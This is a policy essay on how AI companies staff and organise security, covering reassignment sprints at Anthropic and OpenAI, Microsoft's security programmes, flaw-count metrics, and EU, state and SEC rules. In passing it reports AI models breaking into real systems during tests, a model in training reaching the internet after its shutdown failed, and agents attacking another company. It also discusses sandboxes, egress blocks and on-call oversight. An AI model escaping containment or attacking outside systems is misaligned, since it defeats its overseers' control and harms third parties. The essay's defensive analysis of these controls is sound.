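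Asking a person to approve every action is a poor way for a small team to oversee agents. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour and each approval takes thirty seconds, the approvals fill 50 minutes of every hour, so one employee could supervise only one agent. Approval works better if the company requires it only for the few actions it cannot undo.

In a very small company, nobody may be available to give that approval. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" under its new review rule. A start-up with only one engineer has no peer, but it could delay permanent deletion instead. If deleted data stays recoverable for three days, and no agent can shorten that period, the engineer has time to notice a mistaken deletion after a weekend. The company pays for some extra storage, and it may need an exception for data that a customer has asked it to erase.

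Agents that do security work need somewhat different limits, because they sometimes have to act while staff are asleep. A company could let such an agent suspend an account or disconnect a machine, since staff can reverse both in the morning. It should also limit how many accounts the agent can suspend in an hour. Otherwise a false alarm, or an attacker who knows how to cause one, could lock out every employee who might reverse the suspensions.

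## Does moving engineers into security for a few months work?

Temporary reassignment means moving engineers or researchers from their normal work to security for a limited period. It works for jobs that have an end, such as deleting unused accounts or closing a list of known holes, but less well for the many security jobs that are ongoing. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried it in 2026, but neither appears to have published a comparison of its security before and after. Microsoft halted work on Windows for the same purpose in 2002, so its experience gives a better idea of how long the benefits last.

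### Anthropic's effort of April 2026

Anthropic's security team started its effort in early April 2026 because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic described the effort in a 31 August post about incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during outside tests, but the company discovered those incidents more than three months after the effort began.

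Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) or reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good answers). Product teams stopped developing most new features.

The 150 engineers were probably just under 5% of Anthropic's workforce that spring. If the old 8% share still held, about 260 permanent staff worked in or near security, and the borrowed engineers enlarged that group by more than half, although some of them worked on reliability or privacy.

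Anthropic lists six results. The right-hand column gives the main danger that each one reduces.

| Change | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|
| Cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data | A thief needs only one stolen account |
| Blocking all outbound traffic from computing clusters by default | Weights leave, or an agent reaches outside systems |
| Making internal services verify each other's identity | An intruder in one service poses as another |
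| Retiring old configurations and shared internal services | One neglected system opens a route to many others |
| Tightening the isolated environments in which programs run | A program breaks out into the machine beneath it |
| Recording more activity on individual machines | An intruder or agent goes unnoticed |

Most of these changes suit borrowed engineers because the engineers can finish them. A default block on traffic also keeps working after they leave, unless people add too many exceptions. But someone has to respond to what the additional recording reveals for as long as the machines run.

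Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better than a fixed end date because a manager cannot get engineers back just by waiting. But Anthropic has not published the criteria or said who judged whether a team had met them.

Later events showed that the effort had missed outside evaluations, and in October Cathedral still got in through purchased business software. By Anthropic's account, that break-in did not reach the weights or source code, which fits an effort that concentrated on the most valuable systems. The company also postponed its own longer-term security research to do the hardening.

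### OpenAI's August reassignment and its next sprint

OpenAI's reassignment came in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Accounts differ on whether a quarter of its production engineers moved to security or a quarter of its developers only set aside some time for it. If OpenAI had 400 engineers (an invented figure), moving a quarter of them full-time would add 100 people to security, while one day a week from those 100 would add the equivalent of 20.

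Engineers who work on security part-time can repair systems they already know and remain available to maintain them. But they keep their old deadlines, and a manager who needs a feature by Friday can easily postpone their security work.

In September, at most seven weeks after the reassignment began, a model in training reached the internet and the automatic shutdown failed. Several weeks of extra staff had not been enough to secure the system that mattered most. The escape does not show that the engineers achieved nothing, because seven weeks is little time to rebuild a large research system.

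On 3 November OpenAI announced in a post reproduced by Mediafax that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Researchers from Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using the company's models to attack its defences. The post also announced the higher bug bounty rewards. Reuters had recently asked the company about its employees' security warnings, so publicity may have influenced the timing.

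The announcement gives no length, number of staff or exit criteria for the sprint. The word "next" suggests that OpenAI expects to hold sprints repeatedly. That would be more useful than holding one, because a later sprint can check whether earlier repairs still work, provided that OpenAI repeats the same attacks rather than only looking for new flaws.

### Anthropic's delay of pre-training

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" that could last up to thirteen, depending on the exact dates. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller internal research projects are continuing.

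Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. Amodei's figures cover all four kinds of work, so they don't show how many people joined the security team. The press accounts give no return dates, so some of the moves may be permanent.

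Delaying the training run makes the transfers easier, because pre-training engineers have less to do when no large run is starting. The company will want many of them back in January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by then, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. This applies exit criteria to the model as well as the staff, but again Anthropic decides when it has done enough.

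Some of the measures should outlast the transfers. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on highly restricted clusters, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for security and safety work once it is cleared for internal use, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Security staff would therefore have up to two weeks to use the model to look for flaws before other researchers build on it.

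Anthropic is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own where it can, which could close routes like the one Cathedral used. But Anthropic then has to maintain each replacement. When a researcher finds a flaw in a commercial product, the supplier fixes it for every customer. If the engineers who wrote an internal replacement have returned to model training, the permanent staff will have to find and fix its flaws themselves.

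Amodei separately described holding back general release of some advanced models and limiting internal use of one. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the postponed models had not met the standards Anthropic considered necessary for more capable systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling such delays "costly". Anthropic still released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

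#### Is this the pause in the prospectus?

Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Hindustan Times (2026) describes a pause of more than a month before the company continued training, which sounds like an earlier delay that had ended. But in the filing, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month", which could also describe a delay that had yet to begin.

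The two passages very probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pre-training of a new leading model, both say the aim was to protect its weights, and "at least six weeks" is more than a month. The main difference is that Amodei also gives alignment as a reason. If the delays were separate, Anthropic would have had to hold back two such models within a few months. Tech Trenches also treats them as one delay, but neither passage refers to the other, so the match remains an inference.

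The October filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That may be narrowly true, but Anthropic had said in August that the July incidents made hardening more urgent than it had believed.

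#### Can outsiders check the delay?

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and moved on to their next stage as planned. Tech Trenches similarly notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

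Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If they could read the autumn's planning documents and see which jobs the clusters ran in November and December, they could confirm the delay and its length. They could also count how many of the reassigned staff actually worked on security.

### What 18,000 fixed issues mean

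Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a figure he called "representative" of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, which quotes the passage, agrees and says other companies that scanned their systems with Mythos have found even more. So the number does not show that Anthropic was unusually careless, or that it is now secure.

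The total partly reflects how hard Anthropic looked. Suppose one company finds and fixes 18,000 of its 20,000 flaws, while another finds and fixes 900 of its 1,000. The first company still has 2,000 flaws, compared with 100 at the second. An outsider who knew only the number of repairs would probably mistake the first company for the safer one.

The number of issues also depends on how they are counted. A wrong setting copied to 500 machines could be one issue or 500. An outdated program on a computer with no access to anything important might count the same as a flaw that exposes the model's weights. Attackers also combine flaws, as Hacktron did to reach OpenAI's code, so fixing thousands of minor flaws may improve security less than fixing one that such an attack depends on.

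A company can estimate how many flaws it has missed by running two independent searches of the same system. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second search found 40% of the flaws that the first found. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total would be 80 divided by 0.4, or 200. The two searches together found 140, so about 60 would remain.

This method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are about equally hard to find. Two teams using the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. This could happen if Cathedral's researchers and OpenAI's own staff both search with OpenAI's models. A search by people using different tools would be a better check.

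Testing what an attacker can do is more informative than counting flaws. A company could hire the same red team before a hardening effort, at its end and six months later, and give it the same starting access each time. The company would record how long the team took to reach a harmless file stored with the weights, how soon someone noticed, and how soon staff cut off access. It could also track how many accounts have standing access to the weights and how long the most serious flaws stay open. If the red team needed two days to reach the file in the first test, three weeks in the second and two days again in the third, the repairs had not lasted.

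### Microsoft in 2002 and after 2023

Microsoft has tried both a short halt in development and a longer programme. In January 2002, after worms had spread through flaws in its products, Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The following month, the Windows division stopped normal development. About 8,500 people took security training, then searched existing code for flaws and removed risky features. This took about two months instead of the planned one.

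In its first year, Windows Server 2003, the first major version released afterwards, had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000, by Microsoft's own count. This is better evidence than the number of repairs, because it concerns flaws that remained after release. But in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was still in the new version, even though thousands of people had searched the code.

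The more lasting result came in 2004, when Microsoft made security steps mandatory for most of its products. Teams had to consider likely attacks during design, test for common flaws and pass a final security review before release. Thousands of developers had learned the basics of security during the halt, which probably made the permanent rules easier to introduce.

The longer programme, the Secure Future Initiative, began in November 2023. Earlier that year, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Later in November, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, then read the email of some Microsoft executives. Microsoft did not notice until January 2024. Borrowed engineers are well suited to removing such accounts, if they know the accounts exist.

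In April 2024, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published the only major official review of these problems. The board examined the Chinese attack, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and advised the company to consider putting security improvements ahead of new features. Microsoft then expanded the initiative. By September 2024, it said it had committed the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, about 15% of its 228,000 employees. That figure adds up parts of many people's time, so it does not mean 34,000 engineers left their normal jobs.

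Microsoft also changed who was responsible for security. It appointed 13 (later 14) deputy CISOs for particular products and functions. Senior executives reviewed progress every week and reported to the board every quarter. One third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's bonus came to depend on security.

The pay rule affects only a small part of what the executives earn. In 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and the board cut it by about half. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. The deputy CISOs may matter more, because they remain in place after a temporary effort ends.

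In April 2025, about 17 months after the initiative began, Microsoft reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that 11 others had seen significant progress. The remaining 12 were further behind, even though Microsoft had moved far more engineers into security than any AI company could. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that an initial update had not fully fixed.

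The review board could not assess whether the initiative had worked, because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Most of the evidence of progress therefore comes from Microsoft. The SharePoint attacks show that two years of work had not made Microsoft's fixes reliable, although they don't prove that the initiative failed, since a company with so many products will always have some flaws.

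### What lasts after the engineers go back

A temporary effort can clear a backlog, but how long it stays clear depends on how quickly new problems arrive and how many the permanent staff can fix. In an invented example, a company has 6,000 open flaws, finds 200 new ones each week and has enough permanent staff to fix 80 a week. Borrowed engineers fix another 620 a week, so the company clears the backlog in 12 weeks. After they leave, the backlog grows by 120 a week and is back to 6,000 in 50 weeks.

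If the engineers also reduce the number of new flaws to 80 a week, the permanent staff can keep up and the list does not grow. The borrowed engineers should therefore spend some time on defaults and automatic checks that prevent whole classes of mistakes, even if they complete fewer repairs as a result. Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic is one example.

AI companies may have less time than Microsoft did before their repairs become outdated. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A sandbox that could contain a company's models in spring may be too weak for the more capable models it has by winter, even if nobody has changed the sandbox for the worse.

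Removing standing access is probably the best use of a short effort. The engineers who run a system know which programs need permissions, and an account without access to the model weights cannot expose them, however careless its owner is. But permissions tend to accumulate again unless they expire automatically. For example, someone grants a researcher access for an urgent experiment, and nobody removes it afterwards.

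Temporary reassignment is a poor way to acquire security expertise. A product engineer can learn to fix a known vulnerability in a few days, but needs much longer to learn to recognise an unfamiliar attack in the logs or investigate an employee fairly. Her original team may want her back just as she becomes useful. If she was the only person who understood why a rule exists, the staff who inherit it may keep a useless rule or remove an essential one. Permanent security staff also have less time for their own work while they train and supervise newcomers.

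Extra engineers also help most when somebody already knows what needs doing. Anthropic knows how to reduce the number of accounts that can reach its weights, but nobody has a comparable list of steps that would make a model reliably safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei for assuming that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce AI risks to acceptable levels. This criticism applies more to the alignment half of Anthropic's delay than to the protection of weights, which depends mostly on careful operations.

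Security teams often lose authority when the borrowed engineers leave. Anthropic's security team may have had priority in April because managers had agreed to an exceptional few months. Once product teams resume their normal schedules, security staff need another way to get a dangerous system repaired, such as Microsoft's deputy CISOs. A smaller company could have one engineer in each product team spend a fixed share of her week on security, and give the CISO the right to recall the others if a later red-team test shows that the old attack routes are open again.

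## What do laws and investors require of security staffing?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the AI safety laws of California and New York, and US securities rules do not set a minimum number of security staff. Most of these rules require companies to protect their models or describe how they do so, and let them decide the size of their security teams. The EU code goes furthest, requiring companies that sign it to give the people responsible for risk enough staff and money, but each company initially judges how much is enough.

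| Rule | Duty to have security | Duty to staff it | Duty to give it authority | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with listed measures | "Appropriate" people and money | An executive outside research and product monitors risk | Mainly to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | None | None | Public framework and incident reports to the state |
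| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | None | None | Much as in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| US Regulation S-K, Item 106 | None | None | None | Yearly account of management and board oversight |

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show that they do by following the security commitments in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company first states which attackers it intends to defend against, including insiders. It then takes measures such as keeping a register of every copy of the weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them. The code classifies a model that copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages its training as an insider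 threat, so it covers a company's own agents more directly than RAND's scale does.

Two of the listed measures involve a security team, which handles alerts and incidents and reviews software that can access unreleased weights. But the code allows those reviews to be automated, and a company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A company whose software resolved nearly all its alerts could therefore argue that a very small team was enough.

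The company's management must also oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models. A regulator could use that wording against a company after a disaster, but it is too general to help a CISO much in a budget meeting beforehand. The code is slightly more specific about the teams that evaluate models, which need relevant qualifications, adequate staffing and enough time. It suggests giving them at least 20 business days in most cases. A company that hires an outside evaluator may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that its team is large enough.

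The code is clearer about authority. A company can meet the code's requirements by having a board committee oversee the risks, while the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, has to monitor the risks. Thibault Sottiaux could therefore run both product development and a security initiative at OpenAI, as long as someone without research or product duties monitored the risks. The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it chooses who decides whether they are.

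The code also commits companies to a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign is an anonymous survey in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey at OpenAI would help show whether the employees who complained to Reuters and *The New York Times* were typical.

#### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. It must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

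On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, so a fine based on that year could reach about $138 million. If a security engineer cost $1 million a year, an invented figure, that would pay for 138 engineers for a year.

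The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, receives much more information than the public. Companies that sign the code give the office their full safety and security framework, and a report on each model by the time they release it. The report covers their security measures and any available outside security reviews. It must also describe the resources of the internal teams that evaluated the model, so the office might learn how many evaluators a company has. The code doesn't require companies to describe the security team's resources.

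The office may lack the staff to use all this. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected these rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of that size would have roughly 7 to 20 officials for each. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon meet the computing threshold for these rules.

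### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. They may leave out details to protect their cybersecurity if they explain what kind of information they removed and why.

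A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised that at least 8% of staff would work on security, the company would be legally bound to meet that figure, a duty it could avoid by leaving the figure out. The law therefore makes published frameworks more trustworthy but discourages companies from including staffing figures.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes someone who guards model weights, but may exclude a product engineer who notices an unmonitored test. These employees can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

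Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. The two OpenAI employees who were concerned about poor monitoring emailed executives who cared about the release schedule. A report through this channel would also have reached the directors, if the employees and their complaint qualified.

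New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. The main difference for security staff is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. In both states the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can fail to detect an attack and still comply with the deadline. OpenAI took eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If such an attack is reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have started only once OpenAI detected it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, and neither state requires an outside audit.

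### What listed companies must tell investors

Regulation S-K sets out what companies must disclose to US investors. Under Item 106, a listed company must describe each year any process it has for managing serious cybersecurity risks and say whether it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how its board oversees these risks, which managers are responsible for them, what expertise those managers have and whether they report to the board.

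Securities and Exchange Commission rules do not require a public company to disclose the size or budget of its security team. In 2022 the Commission proposed requiring companies to disclose whether they had a chief information security officer (CISO) and to whom that person reported. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2023, so investors may learn that a CISO informs the board but not who can overrule the CISO.

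Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Item 106 will first apply to its annual report for 2026, which is due by 31 March 2027 if its financial year ends in December. There will be no equivalent report from OpenAI to compare it with, because OpenAI is not yet listed, though Khaleej Times says it is considering a listing in 2027. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already files such reports, but they cover the whole group and don't report on Google DeepMind separately.

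Another part of Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose how many people they employ in total, where this is material. Investors can therefore look up Anthropic's total staff of 5,300 but have no right to know how many work on security.

Listed companies must also announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A theft of model weights would probably qualify, but an agent's attack on another company might not, because the rule concerns harm to the listed company's own systems and information. Anthropic might still have to disclose such an attack elsewhere in its filings if it created a serious legal or financial risk.

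#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's share prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns that states and insiders may steal its information, job applicants may use false identities, and outsiders may pressure its employees. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards and monitoring against misuse may be circumvented, outdated or "inadvertently disabled", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

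Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so a long list doesn't mean that a company has many people working on them. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got into real systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The session lengths are more useful than such a list for judging Anthropic's monitoring, because even in the shortest session, someone monitoring the test live would have had hours to intervene. NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced three such cases in July.

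The prospectus also gives investors a reason to dislike security pauses. Anthropic warned that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Training runs can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An investor might therefore want Anthropic to protect its weights while pausing work as rarely as possible. Hiring more security staff could serve both aims if they found problems before the company had to pause.

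Investors can't easily force Anthropic to hire security staff. thezvi reports that the company's founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders could therefore reject a proposal to publish the size of the security team even if every other shareholder voted for it.

Insurers could have more influence, because they can demand better security before covering a company. But Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that cannot buy full cover has less reason to accept an insurer's conditions.

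### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The outside auditor could improve what people know about staffing if the auditor's instructions allow them to pick a past alert and ask who was on duty, what they did and whom they called. The auditor may then discover that the team is too small or too hesitant to act. Checking only that a company has a written procedure for stopping a dangerous test will teach the auditor little.

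In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei has since called for a law requiring this across the industry. According to Mathur, the law would also require independent tests and let regulators block a model's training, internal use and release. The proposals Mathur describes set no minimum for security staff.

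An evaluator with an employee's access could see which staffing requests managers had refused. Those requests show what staff the security chief thought she needed, whereas public documents usually describe the team the company has. The evaluator could also compare the time a procedure allows for an alert with the time staff actually had, and ask on-call staff whether they felt free to stop a run. If a company said 200 people worked on security, the evaluator could find out how many had spent the past month on something else.

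These findings will help outsiders only if the evaluator is allowed to publish them. Companies also control access, so evaluators may worry that they won't be invited back if they write a harsh report. The security team also has to vet and monitor each embedded evaluator, who is another person with inside access. A law could address some of these problems by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and decide what they publish.

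### Should the law set a minimum?

The best reason for a legal minimum on security staffing is the incentive problem discussed earlier. If the same rule bound every company, a careful company would not fall behind its rivals. A minimum would also protect the security team's budget from an executive who wanted to move the team's engineers to a delayed product.

Large developers could afford a security team of several hundred people. A team of 530, the top of Anthropic's old range for a company of its present size, would cost $530 million a year at $1 million per person, an invented figure. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, so the team would cost about 0.4% of that each year. Finding so many good security engineers would be harder than paying them, especially if every developer had to hire at once.

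The most practical objection to requiring a minimum share of security staff is that companies could meet it by relabelling existing employees. Suppose the law requires 5% of staff to work on security, and a company of 5,000 has 150 such people. It could fill the other 100 positions by renaming its laptop support desk "endpoint security". It could also move its sales staff to a separate company, which would lower the requirement without making anything safer. A minimum budget has similar problems, because a company could count part of its cloud contracts as security spending.

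Automation also makes any fixed staffing number go out of date. In the earlier example of a company with 30,000 agents, good software cut the number of reviewers from 210 to about 11. A law written before the software existed might force the company to keep the other 199. But if the law set the number at 11, a company with worse software could comply while missing most of its dangerous alerts.

A company could report its security staff numbers to a regulator in confidence, so the worry that publishing them would help attackers is a weak objection to a minimum staffing requirement.

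A better rule would set minimum duties rather than a staffing ratio. For example, it could require a company whose agents have access to important systems to keep someone on duty at all times with the power to stop the agents, and to show in regular unannounced tests that this person responds within 15 minutes. The company could meet the standard with more people, better software or fewer agents, but not by relabeling support staff as security staff.

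Such a rule still would not tell outsiders how many people work on security, and no existing rule produces a figure they can compare across companies. Item 106 comes closest, because companies already file a cybersecurity statement every year in a common format. If regulators added a line for full-time security staff and defined who counts, investors could divide that number by total headcount. Private companies such as OpenAI would still be exempt, so a state law or the EU's code would have to include the same disclosure for them.
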